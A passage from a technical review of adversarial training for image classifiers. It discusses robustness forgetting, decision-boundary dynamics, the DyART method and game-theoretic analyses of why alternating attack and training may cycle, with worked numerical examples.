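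Perturbations can grow stronger when they are carried from one epoch to the next. Zheng and colleagues took one PGD step per epoch, starting from the previous epoch's perturbation. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, this raised the loss as much as a 12-step attack from scratch. On MNIST, 40 such steps matched a 35-step attack.

This result concerns attacks that succeed, while Wang and Ding saved examples from attacks that failed. A network can forget only an example it once classified correctly, so an error that persists from one epoch to the next is not forgetting. High transfer is therefore weak evidence about the examples that the network had classified correctly.

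A ratio of totals can also hide changes in individual examples. Suppose 530 of 1,000 adversarial examples fool the network at epoch 30, and 493 of the same 1,000 fool it at epoch 31. The ratio is 0.93. It could be that 37 examples stopped fooling the network and nothing else changed, or that 87 stopped and 50 others started, since 530 − 87 + 50 = 493. In the second case, the network has forgotten 50 of the 470 examples it had classified correctly, or about 11%, in a single epoch. The published ratios cannot distinguish between these cases.

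Zheng and colleagues agree with Gupta and colleagues about the start of training. They note that the parameters change drastically in the early epochs, which makes perturbations from that phase useless later. Their training method reuses perturbations, but for this reason it discards them every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and starts again.

Their experiments also show that a perturbation is closely tied to the image's crop. The trained network reached 42.55% accuracy under PGD-20 when they reused perturbations without adjusting for the new random crop and flip, and 50.96% when they shifted and mirrored each perturbation to match. Retesting with a saved perturbation on a differently cropped image would therefore make the attack look weaker and understate forgetting.

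### From epoch 115 to epoch 116

The two-dimensional example in *MemLoss* shows forgetting between neighbouring epochs. Soroush Mahdi and colleagues used a two-layer network and an L∞ budget of 0.1. They plotted the decision boundary after epoch 116 twice, once with that epoch's adversarial examples and once with those from epoch 115. More of the epoch 115 examples lay on the wrong side. Training converged four epochs later, so the boundary was still moving enough to cause forgetting near the end.

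The whole boundary is visible in two dimensions, but not for images with 3,072 values. Still, the example shows only that such forgetting can happen. Mahdi and colleagues don't count the points that changed sides and show only one pair of epochs, so readers cannot tell whether the change was typical. A later update could also have moved the boundary back. They hypothesize that this forgetting happens in large networks. In their training method, reusing examples from the previous epoch alone worked better than going further back, which fits the finding that perturbations lose relevance as the network changes.

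### How often individual images change status

A record of every image at every epoch would show how much of the loss is turnover. Dong and colleagues came close to making such a record in their study of data quality. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times, for 160 epochs each, and calculated each training image's learning stability, the share of epochs at which it withstood PGD-10. The ranking of images by stability was consistent across random seeds, training methods and network designs, which suggests that largely the same images cause difficulty each time.

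The published results include the distribution of stability scores, but not how often images gained or lost robustness. The networks tended to learn unstable images late, which may explain many of the low scores. Unstable images also lie closer to the decision boundary, where a small movement can change the result.

Combining the score with the epoch at which an image first withstood the attack would help to separate failures before the network learned the image from failures afterwards. An image with a stability of 0.5 over 160 epochs failed at 80 of them. If it first withstood the attack at epoch 61, 60 of those failures came before the network learned it and 20 came afterwards. If it first did so at epoch 11, 70 came afterwards. Dong and colleagues measured both quantities but did not combine them. Even then, 20 later failures could be one lapse of 20 epochs or 20 separate lapses, and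 only the full sequence of results would show which.

Stability scores from different studies are also hard to compare. They rise with the length of training, because the network eventually fits almost all the training images. The scores depend on network size too. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each design, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that none of the 60 classified correctly. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. A larger network may learn and then forget an image that a smaller one never learns and so cannot forget.

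Dong and colleagues suspect that unstable images also make the network forget other images. Many unstable images are ambiguous even to people, so an attack can add convincing features of another class without exceeding the budget. If the attack makes a blurred bird look like an airplane, the network has to learn to call those airplane features "bird", and may then get worse at recognising real airplanes under attack.

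To test this, they took the most robust network from a training run and trained it for 30 more epochs with attacks aimed mainly at a single class. When the attacks aimed at "airplane", robust test accuracy on airplanes was clearly lower than when they aimed at other classes, while the remaining classes were little affected. The same happened with automobiles and ships. When they used only stable images for the extra training, the differences were small. Normal adversarial training does not aim its attacks at one class, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, but it shows that training on some images can reduce robustness on others. Removing unstable images also reduced robust overfitting, which disappeared on CIFAR-10 when they left out about 30% of the training images for standard adversarial training, or about 50% for TRADES.

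## How one update makes some samples safer and others more exposed

All samples share one set of parameters, so an update that lowers the average loss can still move the decision boundary closer to some of them. Dong and colleagues found that a model became less robust on airplane images after 30 epochs of extra training on other images, but a single update can have the same kind of effect.

### Two samples on opposite sides of a boundary

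The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) shows how this happens. The attacker may again change each input value by up to 0.1. Sample A is the input (0.3, 0.2), labelled +1, with a margin of 0.133. Sample B is (0.2, 0.6), labelled −1. Its score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the prediction is correct, but its margin is only 0.2/3 = 0.067 and an attacker can push it across the boundary. Adversarial training on both samples, with a learning rate of 1, gives these results:

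| Steps taken | Margin of A | Margin of B | Average worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.694 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.124 | 0.677 |

After three steps both margins exceed 0.1, so both samples are robust. Training continues because the average loss can still fall if B's margin keeps growing. After five steps A is a lost sample. The classifier had enough capacity to protect both samples, since it did so after three steps.

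The boundary here is a straight line through the origin. An update can only rotate it, and any small rotation away from one sample brings it closer to the other. The update moves the boundary away from B and toward A mainly because B's input values are larger, so a change in the weights affects B's score more than A's.

A deep network has millions of parameters, so the gradients of two samples rarely oppose each other exactly. Some direction would often widen both margins, but gradient descent on the average loss isn't designed to find it. The same difficulty arises when perturbations in one ball tie for the highest loss, but here the conflict is between different images.

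### A formula for the speed of the boundary

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for how fast one sample's margin changes during training. Let φ(x, θ) be the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. It is positive where the network is right and zero on the decision boundary. If x̂ is the boundary point nearest to a sample, the speed of the boundary relative to that sample is

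s = ( ∇_θ φ(x̂, θ) · θ′ ) / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂, θ)‖_q

Here θ′ is the rate at which the parameters change, which in gradient descent is the negative gradient of the training loss. The subscript q stands for the dual norm, which for an L∞ margin is the sum of the absolute values. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the sample, so the margin is growing.

The numerator is the change the update makes to φ at the old boundary point. If φ rises there, the network now classifies that point correctly, so the boundary has moved further out. The denominator measures how steeply φ changes with the input, and dividing by it turns a change in score into a distance. Where φ is nearly flat, a small change in score moves the boundary a long way.

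For sample A, the nearest boundary point is (0.167, 0.333). In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input. The first update is (−0.031, −0.060), so the top of the fraction is 0.167 × (−0.031) + 0.333 × (−0.060) = −0.025. The bottom is 2 + 1 = 3, which gives a speed of −0.0084. A's margin fell by 0.0083, slightly less than the formula predicts, because the formula is exact only for infinitely small steps. The same calculation for B gives a speed of +0.0134.

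The formula assumes that φ is smooth at x̂ and that x̂ moves continuously as the parameters change, but in a deep network the nearest boundary point can jump to a different part of the boundary. The formula also works for a boundary point that is only locally nearest, but the speed then describes only that part of the boundary, and another part may be closer.

### One update on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues measured these speeds in two partly trained ResNet-18 networks. The first, trained normally, had 85% clean accuracy and no robustness. The second, trained adversarially, had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Both used group normalisation because batch normalisation gives a network different decision boundaries in training and testing. They then gave each network one adversarial training update on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, using PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255.

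Xu and colleagues ran 100 iterations of FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, to find the nearest boundary points. They kept only points that passed a check for being locally nearest. FAB found such points for about 85% of the correctly classified samples.

Among correctly classified samples with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved towards 28.8% of samples in the first network and 29.4% in the second, making them more vulnerable. These samples were in the batch that produced the update, so their own gradients had been pushing the boundary away from them. A random update would move the boundary towards about half of the samples, since reversing an update reverses the boundary's movement relative to every sample, so adversarial training did much better than chance.

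None of them counts as a lost sample, because a sample with a margin below 8/255 was not robust to begin with. The lost samples are those with margins just above 8/255, when the boundary moves into their perturbation balls. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but the two percentages don't measure how often samples are forgotten.

### From one update to a whole epoch

Each image contributes to only one of the 391 updates in a CIFAR-10 epoch. Suppose every update moves the boundary towards 29% of the vulnerable samples and away from the rest, always by the same distance. If the 29% are chosen at random each time, the boundary moves towards a typical sample in about 113 updates per epoch and away from it in about 278, so the sample's margin grows. If they are the same samples each time, their margins shrink until the network misclassifies them. Measuring a single update is not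 enough to tell which of these is happening.

Xu and colleagues measured the share in the most favourable case, in which every sample contributed to the update. It is also likely to be higher in the 390 updates to which a sample contributes nothing.

Xu and colleagues also tracked the share through a whole training run, leaving out the first ten epochs because too few samples were correctly classified by then. The share fell over time but never reached zero. Robust accuracy still became higher on training data than on test data, so the decline in conflicts between training samples did not prevent robust overfitting. They leave the connection between the decline and the overfitting for future research. They also did not follow individual samples from one update to the next, which would be necessary to count the samples that lose robustness.

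Evidence from ordinary training hints that unfavourable movements can add up. Toneva and colleagues recorded how far the correct class trailed the leading class each time a network forgot an image. The images forgotten most often also tended to have the largest gaps. The rank correlation between the number of forgetting events and the correct class's lead, which is negative at an error, was −0.74. If frequent forgetting came only from tiny shifts around images on the boundary, we would expect those gaps to be small.

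### DyART and the priority for small margins

Xu and colleagues designed a training method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), to reduce these conflicts. It adds to the clean loss a cost for each correctly classified sample, which depends on the sample's margin R:

h(R) = (1/α) · e^(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The loss falls as the margin grows, so minimising it pushes the boundary away from the samples. The loss is also convex, so it falls most steeply at small margins. This matters when an update cannot help every sample. A small step lowers the total loss only if the sum of h′(Rᵢ)·sᵢ is negative, where h′ is the slope of the loss and sᵢ is the boundary's speed away from sample i. Suppose the slope is −3 for a sample with a small margin and −1 for one with a larger margin. If an update shrinks the small margin by 1 unit, it must widen the larger one by more than 3 units to lower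 the total. With a straight-line loss, it would only need to widen it by more than 1 unit.

Samples farther than a threshold r₀ from the decision boundary drop out of the robustness term. On CIFAR-10, r₀ is 16/255, twice the usual perturbation budget. A sample that drifts back towards the boundary therefore regains its influence well before it stops being robust, unlike in GAIRAT.

Finding exact margins during training would be too slow, because each iteration of FAB needs a backward pass for every class. DyART needs only one backward pass per iteration because it uses a smoothed boundary, which always lies slightly closer to the sample than the real one. In a timing test with ResNet-18, a DyART update with 20 iterations still took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 milliseconds for PGD-10 training.

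On the first of the two partly trained networks, among samples with margins below 4/255, DyART cut the share whose margins were shrinking from 29.2% to 15.3%. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after full training on CIFAR-10 with a large network, WideResNet-28-10. All three DyART rows use the same threshold and weight on the robustness term.

| Training | Clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
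|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.10% | 71.67% | 54.78% | 21.55% |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |
| DyART, α = 8 | 86.36% | 72.29% | 53.93% | 20.08% |

The main version of DyART, with α = 3, achieves robust accuracy at 8/255 that is 1.5 percentage points higher than standard adversarial training and 0.4 points higher than TRADES. Its clean accuracy is close to that of standard training. On TinyImageNet, DyART raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 16.46% to 18.02%.

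Convexity explains little of this gain. With α = 0, every margin below the threshold has the same priority, and robust accuracy at 8/255 is just as high. Even with α = 3, smaller margins get little extra priority. The slope of the cost function is −e^(−3R), so a sample on the boundary has only about 10% more weight than one with a margin R of 8/255 (0.031). A larger α improves clean accuracy and robustness to small perturbations but reduces robustness to large ones. The gain at 8/255 probably comes from working with margins directly, from the threshold, or from the separate clean loss. Measuring the share of shrinking margins at α = 0 would show whether convexity reduces the conflicts it was meant to reduce.

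### Swings in robust accuracy early in training

Over whole epochs, the movement of the boundary can be large enough to show up in total robust accuracy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and saw robust accuracy swing up and down early in training, then decline late in training from overfitting. The early swings appeared under all six methods that He, Liu and colleagues plotted in *PIAT* (2023), an earlier version of the same work:

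- standard adversarial training with PGD
- TRADES
- GAIRAT
- ALP, which penalises differences between the raw class scores of clean and altered images
- FAT, which trains on the mildest altered images that still fool the network
- MART, which treats misclassified samples differently from correctly classified ones

The pattern is common to several methods, but its size is hard to compare with other results because both papers show the swings as curves and do not give figures in percentage points.

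To look at the boundary directly, Liu and colleagues built a small example with two classes arranged in concentric circles of radius 0.35 and 1. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both circles, so some points always lie near the boundary. A third input has the same distribution in both classes and carries no information about the class. They trained a network with one hidden layer for 50 epochs, using five-step PGD with a budget of 0.1, and examined the epochs at which robustness suddenly dropped.

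Liu and colleagues' main example is epoch 27, during which the boundary shifted sharply. Afterwards, the network correctly classified a point of one class near the lower left of the boundary but misclassified several points of the other class at the upper left and upper right. This is the trade between A and B on a larger scale, with more losses than gains. The plots show it for a few points, and the researchers do not count how many changed sides.

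He and colleagues suggest that the swings cause further swings. A large shift in the boundary makes the next epoch's adversarial examples very different from the last ones, and training on the new examples moves the boundary again. Other researchers have proved that simplified versions of this process can cycle forever.

### The role of the learning rate

He and colleagues blame the large learning rate used early in training. The concentric-circles example can't settle this, because Liu and colleagues chose its learning rate of 0.5 to reproduce the difficulty they had seen on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 started at 0.01, a fiftieth of that rate. The two values are not directly comparable, since step size also depends on gradient size, but the example may exaggerate the effect.

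Lowering the learning rate reduces θ′, and therefore every speed in the formula, by the same factor. The boundary then moves less in each update, but still towards the same samples. A lower rate should make the swings smaller without changing the share of samples whose margins shrink in a given update. He et al. add that it slows training and may replace the swings with overfitting, so they instead blend each epoch's parameters with earlier ones.

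Results from other training runs support a link with the learning rate. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) describes an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 whose robust accuracy jumped when the learning rate dropped two-thirds of the way through training. The paper does not track individual samples, but the jump is what one would expect if large steps had kept undoing each other's gains.

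Results from averaging the parameters over many updates support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that averaged parameters reached about 50% robust accuracy under PGD-40 early in training. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) gives the usual reasoning that training tends to oscillate, depending on the learning rate, so the average should lie near the centre of the oscillation. If the parameters moved steadily in one direction, their average would lag behind them.

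Some swings in measured robustness may come from the attack rather than the network. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes training runs in which PGD greatly overestimates robustness. In these runs, a quantity called FOSC is high when the attack has stopped short of a peak in the loss. One run corrected itself at epoch 142, when FOSC dropped to nearly zero and clean training accuracy fell. Robust accuracy measured with PGD can fall at such a moment simply because the attack works again.

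### The pull of misclassified samples

Misclassified samples pull hardest on the boundary, which makes conflicts between samples matter more. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the distance between images and the boundary over 40 epochs. Their main example is a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing pictures. For adversarial training, they replaced half of each batch with PGD examples.

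Misclassified images lay much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, and their average distance kept shrinking after the first few epochs. This helps misclassified images, because the network classifies them correctly once the boundary has passed them. Under adversarial training, the average margin of correctly classified images stayed stable or grew. Mickisch and colleagues attribute the difference to the cross-entropy loss, which penalises errors heavily and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images. This movement can reduce the margins of correctly classified images in the boundary's path, and a stable average could hide those losses.

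The average distance may also shrink because newly misclassified images are still close to the boundary, so they lower the average even if the boundary does not approach the older errors. Mickisch and colleagues reply that most images misclassified in one epoch were also misclassified in the previous one, but they show this only for ordinary training. They also estimated distances with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation and can overestimate the true distance.

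Adversarial training makes the pull more uneven. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images by the length of the "error vector", the difference between the network's probabilities and the correct answer. This length approximates the size of an image's loss gradient, and it increased more under attack for the hard images than for the easy ones. With two classes, an image whose correct label has a probability of 0.3 under attack has an error vector of length 0.99, compared with 0.14 at a probability of 0.9, so by this measure it pulls about seven times as strongly.

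Some hard images keep influencing the model's updates without ever becoming robust. Lee and Chung studied this theoretically, using a two-layer student network that learns from the predictions of a robust teacher network. Some training images contain a robust feature that the student cannot represent. If the teacher's predictions on those images are confident, the student can reduce its loss on them only by memorising random noise, which eventually outweighs the robust feature it had learned from the other images. If the teacher's predictions are uncertain, the pressure to memorise largely disappears. The proof assumes that the student cannot represent the feature, so it does not show how often this happens in real networks.

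## Why alternating attack and training may never settle

Adversarial training resembles a repeated game between an attacker, who chooses perturbations, and a defender, who chooses the classifier's parameters. In each round, the attacker responds to the current classifier, and the defender then responds to the new attack. Even if both sides respond perfectly, the game may go on forever, with each new classifier losing robustness that the previous one had.

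### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is the move that gives a player the best result against a fixed move by the opponent. The attacker's best response is the exact solution of the inner maximisation for every sample. The defender's best response is the set of parameters with the lowest average loss on the samples as the attacker last altered them. The game is zero-sum because the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

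A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves that are best responses to each other. It is pure if both players make a definite choice, and mixed if they choose at random with fixed probabilities. At an equilibrium, retraining on the current attack can't improve the classifier, and no other attack does more damage.

A solution to the min-max problem only has to minimize the worst-case loss, with the attacker moving second. Its parameters may not be the best response to the attack that follows. If they aren't, retraining on that attack moves the classifier away from the solution.

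### A weight that changes sign every round

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that the game can fail to settle even for a linear classifier. Their result rests on these premises:

- There are two classes, +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the input values, or features.
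- Each feature has mean μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. Within a class the features are independent, but they can have any distribution.
- The defender minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·w·x), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. The hinge loss is zero once the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1.
- The attacker may change each feature by up to ε.
- Both players make full best responses, so the defender retrains to the optimum after every attack.

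Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, meaning the attacker can move its class mean to zero or beyond. Because the classifier is linear, the worst perturbation shifts every sample of a class in the same way.

The theorem is that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and the reverse holds for a negative weight. Suppose the weight is positive. The attacker subtracts ε from the feature in class +1 and adds ε in class −1, so the mean in class +1 becomes μ − ε, which is zero or less. If the retrained classifier still gave the feature a positive weight, the feature would on average push scores towards the wrong class or have no effect. Because the hinge loss is convex and the features are independent, setting that weight to zero would not raise the expected loss and would reduce the penalty, so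 a positive weight cannot be optimal.

Alternating signs don't rule out convergence, since the weights could shrink towards zero as they alternate. Balcan and colleagues show that this doesn't happen for data with one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features whose positive means are less than half the budget, provided there are enough weak features and λ is large enough. Every retrained classifier then has a substantial share of its squared weight on the weak features, and its total weight stays above a fixed minimum. A weight that changes sign has to move by at least its own size, so the classifier never converges.

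### The cycle in one dimension

Suppose a single feature equals 0.3 for every sample in class +1 and −0.3 for every sample in class −1, and the budget is 0.5. With a small penalty (λ of 0.04 or less), the defender's best response is the smallest weight that brings the hinge loss to zero. The table tracks class +1, starting from ordinary training.

| Round | Attack | Mean after the attack | Retrained weight |
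|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Each classifier perfectly fits the attack it trained on but fails completely against the next one. The classifiers with weight −5 also misclassify every unaltered sample.

The classifier from round 2 is correct on the altered value 0.8 and the classifier from round 3 is wrong on it, so the defender has forgotten a saved adversarial example. No samples are lost, however, because the decision boundary is always at zero and no sample ever has a margin above 0.3. The sign-flip theorem shows how a classifier can forget perturbations, which is not the same as losing robustness it once had.

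Minimising the worst-case loss directly avoids the cycle. That loss is 1 + 0.2w for a positive weight and 1 + 0.8|w| for a negative one, so the best weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. They insert the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss, minimise the result, and prove that every non-robust feature then gets a weight of zero. This leaves the classifier in the example with nothing to predict with, but a classifier with robust features could rely on those.

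The game also has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts the feature by −0.3 instead of −0.5. This makes the class mean zero, so the defender's best weight is zero, and every attack does equally well against a zero weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions, and that the defender's classifier is the same in all of them. The equilibrium attack uses only part of the budget on non-robust features, because pushing a feature further would make it predictive again with the opposite sign. Adversarial training doesn't reach this equilibrium because its attacker always uses the whole budget.

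### Experiments with linear classifiers

Balcan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with one strong feature, correct for 70% of samples, and 2,000 weak features with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Together, the weak features identify the class almost without error, but an attacker with the budget of 0.02 used in the test can reverse all of them at once. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation reached 70% on both. These robust accuracies are exact because the classifier is linear.

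They also trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on MNIST, with five gradient steps after each attack. At an attack budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% with direct minimisation and 20% with alternating training. The weights also kept changing almost three times as much per round with alternating training. At 96/255, robust accuracy was still about 50% with direct minimisation but 0% with alternating training. At 128/255, both methods failed completely.

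The gap between the two methods depended on how many gradient steps the defender took between attacks. With one step, they were about equally robust. Taking two steps instead of one lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and taking three lowered it by almost 20.

### What changes when training takes small steps

The assumption of a full best response is the one furthest from practice. The standard training loop takes only one gradient step on a batch, then attacks the updated parameters on the next batch.

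Danskin's theorem explains the equal results at one step, which Balcan and colleagues describe as surprising. Unless several attacks tie for the highest loss, taking one training step after each exact attack follows the gradient of the worst-case loss, as direct minimisation does.

The one-dimensional example still cycles, though on a much smaller scale. Take the hinge loss without a penalty and a step size of 0.1. While the weight is positive, the attacked mean is −0.2 and each step lowers the weight by 0.02. While it is negative, the attacked mean is 0.8 and each step raises the weight by 0.08. Starting from 0.01, the weight repeats the values

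0.01, −0.01, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03

With a step size of 0.01, all five are ten times smaller. If the step size falls slowly towards zero during training, the weight does too. Even a tiny negative weight reverses every prediction here because there is only one feature, but it would hardly matter in a classifier with strong robust features.

Small steps work well on easier data. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, assume that some linear classifier separates the training data with a margin γ larger than the budget. They prove that gradient steps on current adversarial examples bring every margin up to the budget, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as γ approaches the budget. Without adversarial examples, gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to do the same. Their assumption guarantees that a fully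 robust classifier exists, whereas non-robust features carry most of the predictive signal in the data of Balcan and colleagues.

Charles and colleagues also analysed a defender who keeps every adversarial example from earlier rounds and fits the whole collection perfectly each time. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach even a small margin grows exponentially with the number of input values. This is because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of boundaries that separate the data narrowly, and fitting the attacks on one leaves many others available. A defender can therefore fit every past adversarial example and still be vulnerable to the next attack. However, the proof assumes the fitting procedure may return the worst boundary available, and there is no reason to expect gradient training to do that.

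*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, July 2026) studies linear models trained on a stream of new samples under L2 attacks. For least-squares regression under attack, no constant learning rate guarantees that training moves steadily closer to the most robust solution, although such rates exist for ordinary least squares on noise-free data. One reason is that the errors, and therefore the updates, are zero at the solution of the ordinary problem, while an attacker can keep both above zero. The paper does not show that training must cycle. It gives an equation for the limit when training does converge, and this limit is the solution of a regression with a penalty on large weights.

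### When an equilibrium exists

The existence of a pure equilibrium can depend on whether the game penalizes the attacker for useless changes. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker a small penalty based on either the share of samples it altered or the average distance it moved them. They proved that no pure equilibrium then exists for two-class problems with overlapping classes.

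If the attacker is penalized for the share of samples it alters, it moves only those that can cross the decision boundary. This removes the class +1 samples from a strip on their side of the boundary. The few class −1 samples in the strip are now the majority there, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip as −1. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

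Without the penalty for unnecessary changes, an equilibrium can exist. Pinot and colleagues give the example of two overlapping bell curves on a line. The attacker pushes every point towards the middle, whether or not this causes an error, and the best boundary stays where it was. The game of Balcan and colleagues also has no such penalty, so its equilibrium does not contradict this theorem. PGD has no such penalty either. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, but their proof covers only an attacker who avoids unnecessary changes.

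They also prove that a random mixture of two classifiers can beat any single one against the penalised attacker. The second classifier is the best response to the optimal attack on the first, so an attack that fools one tends to fail on the other. On CIFAR-10, they report 55% accuracy under PGD for such a mixture, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

The 55% is probably too high. The mixture used its first classifier, also adversarially trained, with probability 0.8. If that classifier was as robust as the single network, an attacker could attack it alone and hold the mixture's accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6%. In that case, the attack in the test was not the strongest available.

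In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both the attacker and the defender randomise, and illustrate the benefit with points on a line. Half of the samples are at 0 and belong to class −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these belong to class +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1, and the defender has two rules. Rule A predicts +1 only to the left of −0.5, and rule B only to the right of 0.5.

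Against either rule alone, the attacker can cause an error on every sample. If the attacker always moves the points at 0 to the right, the defender can switch to rule A and halve the error rate. The attacker then moves them to the left, the defender switches to rule B, and the cycle repeats. If the defender picks a rule at random for each prediction, the attack on those points works only half the time, and the total error rate is 75%. If the attacker also chooses the direction at random, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Randomizing helps only because the defender is limited to these two rules, since always predicting −1 would give an error rate of 50%.

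For general classifiers and bounded losses, Meunier and colleagues prove that moving second gives no advantage when both attacker and defender randomise. Play can then come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, and an exact equilibrium exists if, for example, the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers. Their method for training mixtures raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a little more than one percentage point over a single network, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that many methods for finding mixed equilibria don't apply here because they cannot handle an attacker confined to a perturbation ball.

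### Averaging over past play

In some games, if both players have low regret, the average of all past moves approaches an equilibrium even though the moves themselves keep cycling. A player's regret is the difference between the result of the moves the player made and the result of repeating the best single move in every round.

Suppose the loss g(θ, δ) is convex in the defender's parameters and concave in the attacker's perturbation. Let θ̄ and δ̄ be the averages over all rounds, and suppose each player's average regret is at most r. Then

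max_δ g(θ̄, δ) − r ≤ average loss during play ≤ min_θ g(θ, δ̄) + r

The left side holds because the attacker could not have gained more than r per round by using a fixed perturbation, and because convexity makes the loss of the average classifier no higher than the average of the individual classifiers' losses. The same reasoning, applied to the defender, gives the right side. The worst-case loss of the average classifier is therefore within 2r of the lowest loss any classifier can achieve against the average attack. As r shrinks to zero, the averages approach an equilibrium. *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games* (2020) proves a version of this for networks of more than two players.

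The small-step example fits this result because its loss throughout the cycle is 1 − w(0.3 + δ), which is linear in both w and δ. The attacker pushes the mean down in four of every five steps and up in the fifth, so the average attack is (4 × (−0.5) + 0.5)/5 = −0.3, exactly the equilibrium attack. The average weight is 0.03 and approaches its equilibrium value of zero as the step size shrinks.

Averaging fails when both sides play full best responses. The weights alternate between −5 and 1.25, averaging −1.875, and the attacks average zero instead of −0.3. The attacker's regret explains this. The defender refits after every attack, so the attacker's actual moves cause no loss, whereas shifting class +1 by +0.5 in every round would have caused an average loss of 2.5.

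Low regret does not guarantee that the latest classifier will settle. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) describes a standard low-regret method whose strategies drift away from the equilibrium even as their averages approach it. The guarantee for averages also depends on convexity, as *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) points out, and the loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a third that behaves like neither. Averaged parameters did well in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, which is encouraging, but that guarantee does not explain the result.

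### Deep networks

The linear theory suggests that forgetting should increase with the amount of retraining between attacks. Wang and Ding's tests are consistent with this, since training to convergence on one saved set after another caused far more forgetting than ordinary adversarial training. The comparison is only rough, because the saved sets were not made by attacking the network being trained.

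The sign-flip theorem does not carry over to deep networks, which have no single weight for each feature and whose worst perturbation differs from image to image. The definition of a non-robust feature is also based only on class means. Balcan and colleagues note that two classes can have the same mean but such different distributions that no small perturbation makes them alike. A deep network could use such a feature even though a linear classifier cannot. Other researchers saw robustness swing in neural networks, which is consistent with the game account but could have other causes, such as a high learning rate.

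Neither player finds an exact best response in a deep network. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how far the attacker falls short with FOSC, the quantity that exposed weak attacks on TRADES. For an L∞ budget, it is

ε·‖∇ₓL‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇ₓL

where x′ is the altered image and the gradient is the one at x′. The first term is the most that any perturbation could gain if the loss were linear with that gradient, and the second is what the current perturbation gains. A value of zero means that the attack has nothing left to gain by following the gradient, although a higher peak may exist elsewhere in the ball. Wang and colleagues use this measure to prove a convergence guarantee for a training method that starts with weak attacks and gradually strengthens them. In their experiments, replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of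 120 epochs improved final robustness, so a near-perfect response from the attacker is not always best for the defender.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) has the closest recent result for neural networks. It proves that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, with high probability, when each player is a sufficiently wide two-layer network. The game has to be convex for one player and concave for the other in the networks' outputs, even though it is neither in their parameters. Alternation matters because simultaneous steps can diverge in such games.

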